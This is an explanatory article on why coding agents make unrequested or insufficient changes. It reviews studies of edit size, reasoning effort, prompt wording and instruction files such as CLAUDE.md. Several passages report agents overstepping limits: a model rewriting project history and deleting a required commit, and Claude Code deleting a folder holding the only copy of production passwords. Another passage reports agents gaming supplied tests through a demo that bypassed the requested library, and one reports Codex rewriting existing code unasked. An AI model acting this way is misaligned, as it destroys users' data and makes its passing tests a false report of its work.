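The four open models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 pairings with another model, though only 7 of those differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the one commercial model, did not follow the pattern.

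Zhong and colleagues think models pull unfamiliar code towards their own style. In one example, Olmo 3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td`, a change unrelated to the task. Another possible explanation is that the models had to write out the whole function again, and a model may copy text more faithfully when it would have written the same thing anyway. An agent that replaces only selected lines has less opportunity to make such changes. The tasks also differed depending on which model wrote the original code, because each model contributed only the functions it had written correctly. Teams that switch between models may want to watch for larger diffs. The study didn't test edits to code that people had written.

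The same team trained Olmo 3 7B with a reward that multiplies a score for building and passing tests by

1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × size of the model's edit ÷ size of the developer's edit)

where size is the number of changed characters plus one, times the number of changed lines plus one. An edit as large as the developer's keeps 75% of its test score, and one ten times as large keeps 23%. Unlike PRepair, this method needs a human edit for comparison. It cut the average edit score by about half or more, and on code from four of the five models it also raised the share of edits that passed every test. But the trained model returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged, and it often failed to carry a new name through the code when the task required it. A penalty on edit size can evidently produce an agent that does too little.

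### Whether more reasoning effort helps

Overbuilding might also come from haste, in which case more thinking before each action should reduce it. Mehta's study supports this idea less than it first seems to. Raising Claude Opus 4.7 from high effort to the next level increased the number of applications that worked at the first attempt from 5 to 16 out of 18 and cut the corrections a person had to request from 16 to 3, while costing 9 to 29% more. But most of the failures it prevented were in installing and starting the application, where one overlooked detail is enough to stop it from running.

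Correctness improved. Without the design prompt or a browser-testing tool, the amount of code hardly changed, going from about 2,200 lines to 2,150, and Mehta did not measure how much of it was needed. With the design prompt, more effort was associated with more code. Perhaps a model that thinks longer follows its instructions more fully, whatever they are, but the groups are too small to tell.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels in eight models and found that higher effort changes what agents do as well as how long they think. On repository tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average run used 14.7 model calls and cost $0.27 at low effort, compared with 28.4 calls and $1.24 at the highest level tested. In a sample of repository tasks, all eight models checked their work more at high effort, whether they solved the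 task at both ends of the effort scale or failed it at both. On one repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit it had to keep. Most of these comparisons rest on one run per task, so individual reversals like this one may be due to chance.

Gloaguen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured unneeded edits directly, and their results give no reason to expect more effort to reduce them. More effort is worthwhile when a task has many ways to go wrong. For small requests, Sun and colleagues' results favour starting at the lowest effort level and raising it only after a check fails. This approach matched or beat the success rate of constant top effort on every model and benchmark they tried, but it requires a check that can detect mistakes.

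## Wording a request so that the agent does neither too much nor too little

Users can't change how a company trained its model, but they can change their requests. The same model can follow a request's wording too literally and still take too many liberties with details the request leaves open, because it fills those in with its own defaults.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude sometimes takes "can you suggest some changes" literally and only suggests them, even if the user wanted it to edit the code. Anthropic recommends a direct order instead, such as "Change this function to improve its performance." That makes it clear that the agent should edit, but the agent still has to guess how much faster the function has to be, whether its results may change for unusual inputs, and whether the user wants new tests. Wording that stops the agent from doing too little can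 therefore easily lead it to do too much.

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls gaps in a request "unknowns" and explains that Claude fills them with its best guess at what the user wants. Developers can influence those guesses through the harness, using either of two opposite standing instructions that Anthropic offers. One tells Claude to make changes by default, and the other tells it to leave files alone until the user clearly asks for an edit. The same request may therefore produce a diagnosis in one tool and a rewritten file in another.

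### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own models

Anthropic publishes a separate prompting guide for most of its recent models, and OpenAI has one for GPT-5.5. The advice on scope differs from model to model:

| Model | What the maker says it tends to do | What the maker suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Add files, abstractions and flexibility nobody requested | Allow only changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary |
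| Claude Fable 5 | Tidy or refactor unasked at higher effort, and occasionally take other unrequested steps, such as making backup branches | Ask for the simplest thing that works, and for an assessment only when the user is just describing a problem |
| Claude Opus 5 | Widen the task, add steps, or apply its own view of what the task should be | State the limits of narrow tasks, and delete old instructions to double-check the work |
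| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fix nearby code, extend behaviour the task didn't mention, and commit too many test files | Have it report other problems without fixing them, and keep new tests to about one per requested behaviour |
| GPT-5.5 | Handle complex coding work, but with a need for firmer direction | Spell out what to reuse, which tests to expect, what counts as finished, and when to continue or ask |

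These guides also cover doing too little. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model that fixes nearby code unasked also sometimes announces its next step and stops, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. For other models, the topics Anthropic lists include literal instruction following (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5), finishing long tasks (Claude Fable 5.2), and early stopping (Claude Haiku 5.5).

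Fixing one problem can worsen another. One instruction that Anthropic recommends for Fable 5.1 tells the model that nobody is watching and that it should carry on without asking. Anthropic warns that this may also make the model less likely to ask when a request is ambiguous. A team that adds the instruction to prevent needless pauses may therefore find that the model guesses more often.

All of this comes from the makers themselves. Their descriptions of faults are fairly believable, since a company has little reason to invent bad habits for a product it sells, but their claims about remedies need more caution. Anthropic reports that its suggested wording for Fable 5.1 substantially cuts unrequested additions and test code, with no measurable change in task success, but it doesn't publish the figures or the tasks behind this.

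Wording that works well for one model may not suit the next. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that a brief instruction can work as well as a list of every unwanted habit, and that detailed instructions written for older models can make the results worse. Anthropic also says that old instructions to verify the work cause Claude Opus 5 to check excessively. A user who changes models should try removing old instructions before adding new ones.

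### When the agent builds for the tests

Clear wording may not be enough if the agent also has a test that measures something else. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot command-line agent rebuild an interactive web table written for React so that it worked in Angular, a rival toolkit for web interfaces. The agent had the working original as its specification, which left little room for misunderstanding. In every run, the instructions asked for a library of reusable parts and ruled out a single large demo.

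Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the task nine times. In three of each model's runs, the agent had no tests from the researchers. In the other six, it could run 222 tests and see each test's name and result, but could not read the tests.

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries with parts missing. When the researchers later ran the 222 tests, each library passed between 148 and 189 of them. The agents' own tests checked pieces of code in isolation, and none of the agents tried the table in a browser, as a user would.

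With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests. However, the tests needed a page to display the table, so they ran against a demo. In 7 of the 12 runs, the demo contained its own code for at least one major feature, such as sorting rows or resizing columns, and the library's version of that feature was either unused or absent. One GPT-5.5 run produced a demo file of 1,758 lines and no library. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, but it built a proper library that passed 161 of them.

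Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they switched off column resizing in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demo was running its own copy of that feature. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

In half of the runs with tests, the instructions added that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. Claude's demo used the library throughout in all three runs with that warning, but in only one of three without it. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all three runs without the warning and in two of three with it. In the remaining run, it ignored the tests. The warning may have helped Claude, but three runs per group are too few to tell, and the researchers also changed other guidance at the same time.

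The experiment covers one task and two models, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. The agents already had a plain statement of what to build, so a user who writes one also needs a check that fails when the agent ignores it. For the table, the request could say that the sorting tests must fail when someone disables the library's sorting code.

Supplying tests also changed what else Claude delivered. Without supplied tests, each of its three runs included 10 or 11 test files of its own and the file needed to publish the library as a package. None of the six runs with supplied tests included either. A user who wants few new tests might welcome their absence, but anyone who needs the package file would have to ask for it.

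### Saying what the agent may touch

A request can also leave open which files and systems the agent may change. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read sensitive data. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder.

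To test the effect of wording, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions. One version had a block of text headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was allowed to do. The other left out the block and was otherwise identical. These are the shares of runs in Claude Code with at least one overeager action:

| Model running in Claude Code | With the scope stated | With the scope left out |
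|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% occurred when Claude Code ran another company's model, and it amounts to 13 of 76 runs. With Anthropic's own model, the increase was from 3 runs to 12.

The researchers picked these 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound on the effect. In a larger set of 500, where the style of the request, the files and the traps also varied, stating the scope made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the block also fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when the researchers repeated the small test with a different random seed. Stating the scope probably helps, but how much depends heavily on the task.

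The harness mattered more. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. The experiment ran with permission checks off, so people who leave them on should see fewer such actions. Human reviewers rechecked a sample and agreed with about three quarters of the automatic findings of overreach. All the false alarms came from one kind of scenario.

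These figures cover deletions, stray edits and sensitive reads, not patch length. They are good evidence for writing "delete only the `.tmp` files" before a cleanup, but weaker evidence that a similar instruction would shorten a bug fix. Even with the scope stated, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3 of 76 runs, so a permission setting is safer than a written instruction for anything the user can't undo.

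### Whether asking for a smaller change works

Zhu and colleagues added a clause to their repair requests asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. The clause still helped when they reworded it. The original wording also helped a separate group of smaller open models, reducing excess distance from 0.176 to 0.121 and raising the pass rate from 78.8% to 82.8%.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind ParanoiaEval, appears to contradict this. The paper sorted 28 systems from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by whether their prompts asked for small patches. Systems with an explicit request changed an average of 209% more lines than the human developers had, compared with 191% more for systems with no such request. Systems whose prompts only implied a preference for small patches changed 50% more. The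 paper concludes that such instructions barely affect patch size.

The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, as the researchers partly acknowledge by calling the link an association and not a cause. Nobody ran the same system with and without the instruction, and the systems differ in their models and in how they work, as well as in their prompts. Those that repeatedly revised a patch exceeded the size of the human patch by 406%, compared with 96% for those that didn't. Some developers may also have added the instruction because their system was already writing long patches.

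The same paper contains an experiment that points the other way. Luo, Keung and colleagues took finished patches from four systems and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make them more concise. The patches shrank a great deal, but many stopped working:

| Comparison | Kind of task | What changed | Patch size | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One short function with one or two planted faults | The same models, with and without the clause | Excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131 | Pass rate rose by 2.3 points |
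| Luo, Keung and colleagues, leaderboard | Real issues in whole projects | Different systems with different prompts | 209% above the human patch with an explicit request, 191% with none | Not compared by prompt |
| Luo, Keung and colleagues, trimming | Finished patches for the same issues | The same systems' patches, before and after trimming | Average excess fell from 242% to 18% | Each system lost 29 to 44 solved issues, or 8–15% |

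The studies differ in when the model is told to make smaller changes and how hard the task is, not in whether it can make them. In a short function with a tiny fault, the smallest edit is usually the right one, and telling the model to preserve the code steers it towards that edit. In a whole project, a line that looks surplus may be part of the fix. The trimming prompt gave the model the issue, some of the code and the patch, but the model rewrote the patch without running it.

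There is still no controlled test of the preservation clause on ordinary repository work, and the nearest evidence is mixed. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad coding habits to avoid on growing programs, its code became tidier but passed fewer tests. Anthropic, however, reports no loss from its own wording for Fable 5.1. The clause is well worth including for a local bug, and also worth including for a larger change if the user checks more carefully for anything the agent left out.

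If a finished patch is too long, the user can ask the agent to shorten it, but should save the original first and rerun the tests afterwards. RECAP, a tool by Luo, Keung and colleagues, has a mode that does this automatically and restores the original if the shorter patch fails. This mode made patches much smaller without losing any solved issues, but the researchers checked them with the benchmark's own tests, and most users have weaker ones. RECAP's default mode skips the check and relies on a small model trained to trim patches. It cut the average excess to 4%, while the number of solved issues rose by 24 for one system and changed by no more than 4 for the others. Training evidently taught the small model something about which lines it could remove that a plain request to a stronger model did not convey.

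### A vague request and a clearer one

Suppose the owner of the shop's code has noticed that `total_sales` returns the wrong figure and writes:

> The sales total looks off. Can you take a look and clean up the function?

An agent could answer this with a diagnosis and no edit, because the user asked it to take a look. It could also rewrite the function, because the user asked it to clean up. Nothing in the request says what the right total would be. A clearer version might be:

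> `total_sales` in `sales.py` leaves out the last day. For `[10, 20, 30]` it returns 30 but should return 60. Please fix it. We're releasing this afternoon, so I need a change I can review quickly. Keep as much of the existing code as you can, and don't edit any other file except the test file. The import step already rejects missing figures, so this function doesn't need to check for them. As far as I know, nobody has tried to fix this before. Add one test for the example above to `test_sales.py`, and run that file after your last edit. Our server runs the full test suite on every pull request. If the function already returns 60, change nothing and tell me. Otherwise, stop once the test file passes. If you can't fix it within these limits, explain why before going further. List any other problems you notice, but don't fix them.

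The first paragraph states the outcome as an example that anyone can run. It also gives the reason for the request. Anthropic recommends this for Claude Fable 5 because the model then has less to infer. Here the agent can see from the reason why a broad cleanup would be unwelcome today, including kinds that the user didn't think to rule out.

The second paragraph sets the limits and supplies facts that the agent might otherwise miss or guard against. These facts have to be true. If the import step does let missing figures through, the user has persuaded the agent to skip a check that the shop needs. The user includes "as far as I know" for a similar reason, since an earlier failed repair can make a bug look fixed.

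The limit on testing is based on ParanoiaEval's finding that agents do much less unnecessary checking when told how much is enough. The instruction to change nothing if the total is already right adapts the "abstain or fix" prompt, which made agents more likely to leave working code alone. Asking for a list of other problems keeps a record of what the agent notices without putting all the fixes in the same diff.

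No study has compared this whole request with the vague one. Separate experiments support its parts, but mostly on other tasks, and the parts may work less well together than each does alone. The clearer request also takes a few minutes longer to write.

A user who already knows the cause of a fault this small can write a much shorter request: "The loop in `total_sales` stops one day early. Fix that and change nothing else." Anthropic similarly advises Claude Code users to ask directly when the scope is clear and the fix is small, and to save planning for less certain work. The longer request makes sense when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, or when the user can reuse most of the text.

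Larger requests need more protection against the agent doing too little. An agent with a long list of things to leave alone may also leave out something the user wanted. Anthropic's wording for Fable 5.1 guards against this by letting the model fix an existing bug if the requested feature can't work otherwise. It ends with a reminder that the limits apply only to extras and that the model must still implement every requested behaviour in full.

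Suppose the shop now wants totals for each branch as well as for each day. The request should name both outputs, with a small example of each, and say that the daily totals must stay as they are. It should also tell the agent to reuse `total_sales` to add up the sales, and include a way to check this. If somebody deliberately breaks `total_sales`, the tests for the branch totals should fail too.

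## Writing an instruction file that helps

A user who repeats the same limits in every request can write them once in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends the full file as a user message right after the system prompt, which holds Anthropic's own standing instructions, and edits made during a session usually take effect only in the next one. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads only when the agent reads files in that folder, so notes about one part of a project can go there and stay out of sessions that don't use those files.

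The model therefore receives the file in much the same form as a request. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that Claude Code adds a note telling the model that these instructions override its default behaviour, while Codex sends the file without such a note. Neither method forces the model to comply. Anthropic describes the files in its documentation as context, "not enforced configuration", and says that Claude follows specific and concise lines more consistently.

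### What developers put in the file

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and about 336 for Codex. They sorted 332 files by hand and found that 75.9% covered testing, 70.8% coding details such as style, and 68.1% the program's architecture. Only 14.8% mentioned security and 14.5% performance. None of their 16 categories is about how large a change should be, although instructions on that could have counted as coding details.

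Some lines in an instruction file explicitly require extra work. One published example is "write tests for every change". An agent that adds a test file to a one-word fix is following that instruction.

The files also tend to grow, and old instructions tend to stay in them. Of 100 later edits that the researchers read, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found even less upkeep in company repositories, where teams never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first committing them. That count includes other kinds of file, such as saved commands, which may explain part of the difference.

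### Success and cost with and without a file

The most direct test is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind FixedBench. They gave agents the same tasks with no instruction file, with a file the agent had generated using its maker's recommended command, and with the file the project's developers had written.

They used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues from popular projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so the team could test only the first two conditions there. To test the third, they built CTXBench, which has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. A language model wrote new hidden tests for these tasks. The researchers reviewed the tests and loosened them for 25 tasks where they were too strict. Each agent tried each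 task once per condition. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Agent and model | Lite, no file | Lite, generated file | CTXBench, no file | CTXBench, generated file | CTXBench, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9%, $1.30 | 58.7%, $1.51 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6%, $0.32 | 54.4%, $0.43 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
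| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7%, $0.18 | 47.6%, $0.22 | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1%, $0.12 | 32.4%, $0.13 | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

Averaged over the four agents, a generated file lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by about 2 points on CTXBench, while a developer-written file raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be chance (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). The developers' files beat the generated ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038). Both kinds of file raised costs much more clearly, with generated files adding 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files adding about 19%.

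Success rates stayed flat even though agents followed the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched and read more of the project, and wrote more files. Most instruction files contain an overview of the codebase, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Much of that text probably repeated the project's documentation, since generated instruction files raised success by an average of 2.7 points when the researchers deleted that documentation.

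In one part of the experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section about testing from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Its cost fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in the share of tasks solved.

### What an equivalence test can rule out

Those models date from 2025. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The agents worked with no context file, with the project's whole file in the prompt, or with a set of topic pages they could open as needed. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, drawn from three Python projects, with three tries per task in each condition.

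| Agent | No file | Whole file | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

An ordinary significance test can't show that a file makes no difference, because a small study may miss one. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin and checks whether the data exclude any larger difference in either direction. Khatri resampled the tasks 10,000 times, recalculated the difference between two conditions each time, and checked whether the middle 95% of the results stayed within the margin. They did with a margin of 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. On tasks like these, a file therefore seems unlikely to raise success by 20 points, but it could still raise or lower it by 5.

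Even the 20-point reading needs caution. Khatri's simulation found that a study with 17 tasks would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The margins were narrow at least partly because, on most tasks, the agent passed every run or failed every run, whatever it had read. Codex passed 7 of 12 runs without a file and 5 of 12 with one on four tasks chosen because its results varied between runs, but that is far too few runs to show whether the file made a difference.

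Khatri also read the failures that came closest to passing. In one, the agent retried a request after its login token expired, but the task required it to renew the token before then. In another, the agent identified the relevant rule but implemented the check incorrectly. A page of project notes may not have prevented either mistake.

### A case where the file supplies what is missing

Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tested the opposite case, where the agent could write working code but didn't know the project's customs. The test project had four rules, such as reading the current time only through the project's clock module. Code that breaks such a rule still runs, so nothing warns the agent. A tool turned a simulated developer's repeated corrections into short instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then attempted new tasks with and without them.

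The instructions raised the pass rate by 55 points on tasks involving the house rules (95% interval 34 to 74) and lowered it by 0.8 points on ordinary bugs. Giampieri built the project around house rules that the model tended to break, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a typical repository would see. The difference between the two kinds of task is more useful, and it fits what Gloaguen and colleagues and Khatri found if most of their tasks depended on skill rather than on unwritten rules.

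The gain also depended on the model. One set of instructions added 66.7 points for Haiku 4.5 but 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 5, which already followed most of the customs. How the instructions reached the agent mattered too. Most of those the tool kept were rules that Claude Code loads automatically when the agent opens a matching file. When the advice was a skill, an optional guide whose title and description appear on every turn, the agent never opened it in 198 attempts.

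### When the file and the code disagree

An instruction file describes a project as it was when somebody wrote it. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with outdated instruction files. In one, the file prescribed `print` for status messages although every module had moved to a logging library. They asked Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each project, and ran each combination twice.

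In 720 choices between the two conventions, the agents followed the old instruction file 90.1% of the time and the code 4.2% of the time. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its closing message in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs.

In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex went further and rewrote the existing code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, although the user had asked only for a new feature. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20.

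Xu and Wu stopped this by adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project that person works on. They instructed the agent to follow existing code over documentation when the two disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and no agent rewrote existing code. Tests passed in all 160 runs with the sentence and in 89.4% of runs without it.

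Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the way models learn to rank their inputs. Training teaches them to prioritise instructions over tool output, so that a hostile web page can't take control of an agent. The agent receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment never varied how the agent received either one. The agents may instead have assumed that the file described what the user currently wanted.

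Sometimes that would be the right guess. A team may write down a new convention before converting its existing code, and the added sentence would then lead the agent to copy the old style. The study included only files that were out of date, so it can't show how often this would happen. A team in the middle of such a change should name it in the file as an exception.

### Anthropic's cut to its own instructions

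Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its own coding tests. In the old prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. In the new one, it tells Claude to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. Anthropic also found conflicting instructions within a single request, some calling for documentation and others forbidding comments.

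This result comes from the agent's maker, Anthropic, which doesn't publish the evaluations or how small a loss they could have detected. Anthropic also moved some of the text instead of deleting it. For example, its guidance on code review and verification is now in skills, and the full definitions of some tools load only when the agent searches for them.

The cut is still a good reason to delete general coding advice that a stronger model no longer needs, but a weaker reason to delete facts about a project. A stronger model is no better able to infer that the full test suite takes 20 minutes. Anthropic similarly advises describing the repository briefly in CLAUDE.md, spending most of the file on the repository's pitfalls, and leaving out what Claude can find by looking at the repository.

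### Whether anyone measured overbuilding

Gloaguen et al. and Khatri measured whether the hidden tests passed and what the work cost, but mostly not how much unneeded code the agents wrote. An instruction file could therefore halve or double the unneeded code in every patch without changing the success rate in either study.

The 20 Codex runs in Xu and Wu's experiment are direct evidence that an instruction file can cause over-editing, but only for stale files. Xu and Wu counted a rewrite only when it removed at least 20 existing lines. In Mehta's experiment, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more code for the same specification when CLAUDE.md contained a design prompt.

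Instruction files can also reduce unnecessary work. In one project in Khatri's study, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.44 times per attempt on average with the file and 3.67 times without it. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, and the averages cover just four tasks. In one of them, Claude Code ran the suite slightly more often with the file.

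*Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a rule file with 16 sections cut the average length of GPT-4.1-mini's code on 40 short tasks from 1,040.6 characters to 454.1. Removing the single section on brevity added back 61.6 characters, while removing the four sections on process and budget made the code very slightly shorter. However, these results come from an old, small model writing standalone code, so they may not apply to an agent editing a repository. Shorter code also doesn't necessarily mean that the model left out more of what nobody needed.

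Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared public repositories before and after they adopted coding agents. Among those with no earlier AI tool, code complexity rose by 53% where the team had committed no AI configuration and by 27% where it had. Complexity rose less in the configured projects even though their lines added rose more, by 69% compared with 48%. If the two complexity estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The configured projects were also more popular, may have had stricter reviewers or stronger models, and in some cases may have written their configuration files after adopting agents. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis.

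Nobody seems to have run the same agent on the same repository tasks with and without a line such as "change only what the request needs" in the instruction file, and counted the unneeded code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* includes a prompt with a similar purpose, which has the agent justify each block of its diff before submitting, but the researchers never ran it during a session.

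In one study, models reviewed their own finished patches and removed code they couldn't justify. About 66% of the removed code was unneeded by the study's stricter check. The models found only 36% of the unneeded code, and their cuts broke 1.8% of the patches. A line in the instruction file asking for this review might be worth trying, provided the agent reruns the tests after its cuts.

### A short file for the shop

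The file below is for the shop whose `total_sales` function appeared earlier. It assumes a program that also reports sales by date.

> - Get today's date from `clock.py`, not from the computer's clock.
> - Run only the test file for the module you changed. The full suite takes 20 minutes, and our server runs it on every pull request.
> - The import step rejects missing figures, so later code doesn't need to check for them.
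> - Change only what the request needs. List other problems you notice, but don't fix them.
> - If a reported bug no longer happens, change nothing and tell me.
> - If this file conflicts with the existing code, follow the code and list the conflict in your final message.

Each line has a different job, and the evidence behind them is uneven:

| Line | Why it is there | How good the evidence is |
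|---|---|---|
| Date | Code that ignores this custom still runs, so the agent gets no other warning | Good in Giampieri's artificial project, mainly for a small model |
| Tests | It limits checking and gives the reason | Khatri's four tasks, and ParanoiaEval's finding that agents respect a stated limit |
| Missing figures | It removes the case for a guard in every later function | Weak: agents in ParanoiaEval often ignored such facts when they had to find them in the project |
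| Scope | It covers the requests in which the user forgets to set a limit | Good for single functions when the wording is in the request, untested in a file |
| Fixed bugs | It makes an unchanged project an acceptable result | Good when the wording is in the request, untested in a file |
| Disagreements | It stops an old line from spoiling new code or causing a rewrite | Strong for Xu and Wu's sentence in the user's own file; this wording and place are untested |

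The line about missing figures is the riskiest because it will stay in the file even if somebody later changes the import step to accept them. The line about disagreements helps only if the agent opens the import code. The shop could add a test that fails when the import step accepts a missing figure, with a comment pointing to the line in the instruction file.

The file leaves out an overview of the folders, style rules that the agent can pick up from nearby code, and general advice to be thorough or write clean code. Agents given an overview did not find the right files any sooner, and advice to be thorough encourages the extra tests and checks that the rest of the file is meant to limit. A user who wants a new test for every bug fix should add a line asking for one, since the scope line may otherwise discourage it.

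### Testing the file

Seeing an instruction work once proves little, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Giampieri tested the same instructions twice on the same tasks, and the pass rates differed by 3.3 points. A fair test therefore needs several tasks and several runs of each.

1. Choose about eight finished changes from the project's history. For each, keep the original request, the code as it stood beforehand, and a test that fails on that code and passes after the change. Include a bug that somebody had already fixed, to see whether the agent leaves it alone, and a larger feature, to see whether the file makes the agent do too little.
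2. Run every task three times with the file and three times without it, each time in a fresh copy of the project. Keep the model, reasoning effort and harness version the same. Remove later commits, as Khatri did, so that the agent can't look up the answer. Turn off the agent's automatic memory, as Xu and Wu did, so that one run can't influence the next.
3. For each run, record whether the hidden test passed, how many lines changed in working code and in tests, how often the agent ran the full suite, and what the run cost.
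4. On the patches that pass, estimate the unneeded code by undoing one block at a time and rerunning the tests.

That makes 48 runs. Together they would cost about $6 to $64, depending on the agent, based on the average costs that Gloaguen and colleagues recorded on CTXBench.

The comparison should go task by task, so that one large feature doesn't swamp seven small fixes. For each task,

*d* = average with the file − average without it

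and the uncertainty of the overall result is

standard error = standard deviation of the *d* values ÷ √(number of tasks)

Suppose the file changes the number of edited lines by −13, −12, −8, −5, −3, −1, 0 and +2 on the eight tasks. The mean is −5 and the standard error is about 2.0. With so few tasks, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors either way, so the file shortens the average change by between 0.4 and 9.6 lines. This suggests that the file works, but the range is too wide to show how well.

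A test this small can reveal a large change in diff size or the number of test runs, but it will miss a moderate loss of correctness. So the user should read every run of any task that passed more often without the file. If the scope line made the agent leave out part of a feature, the diff should show it. Cortex similarly rejects a new instruction that makes any single task noticeably worse, even if the average improves.

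To find out which line is responsible, the user can remove one line and repeat the tasks it applies to. Testing the line about `clock.py`, for example, requires tasks that involve dates. A line that makes no difference on several relevant tasks is a candidate for deletion.

The result holds only for the model and harness that produced it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the standing text that coding agents send to their models, found that Claude Code's policy on comments changed five times across the versions it captured. A user's own line about comments could be necessary under one version and redundant or contradictory under the next, so it is worth running the tasks again after a major update to the model or harness.

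## Having the agent ask before it builds

An instruction file covers only what the user thought of in advance. A new request will still have gaps, and the agent has to fill each one by searching the project, guessing or asking. In the earlier example of a report on last week's sales, the agent can't tell from the code whether the shop's manager means Monday to Sunday or the past seven days.

### Questions, interviews and plans

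In the simplest workflow, the agent reads the relevant code, asks the user for any information it still needs, and starts editing only after the user replies.

For a larger job, the agent may need to interview the user first. Anthropic's field guide suggests the prompt "Interview me one question at a time about anything ambiguous", with priority for questions whose answers would change the architecture. The answers go into a written specification, which the user then takes into a fresh session. A user who doesn't know the relevant part of the code can first ask for a "blind spot pass", in which Claude explains what the user hasn't thought to consider. When users can recognise what they want but can't describe it, the guide recommends a quick mock-up with fake data, or pointing Claude at code that already behaves the right way.

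The agent can also write a plan for the user to approve or correct. The guide has Claude put the decisions the user is most likely to change at the top, such as data formats and anything customers will see, and the mechanical work at the bottom. Unlike a question, a plan can reveal a guess the agent didn't realise it was making. If the plan opens with "the report covers the past seven days", the manager can spot the mistake. But somebody has to read the plan every time, and for a one-line fix it may be longer than the diff.

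Some gaps appear only during the work. The agent can then stop and ask or, as the guide suggests, take the conservative option, record it under "Deviations" in a notes file, and continue. The second approach suits guesses that are easy to undo.

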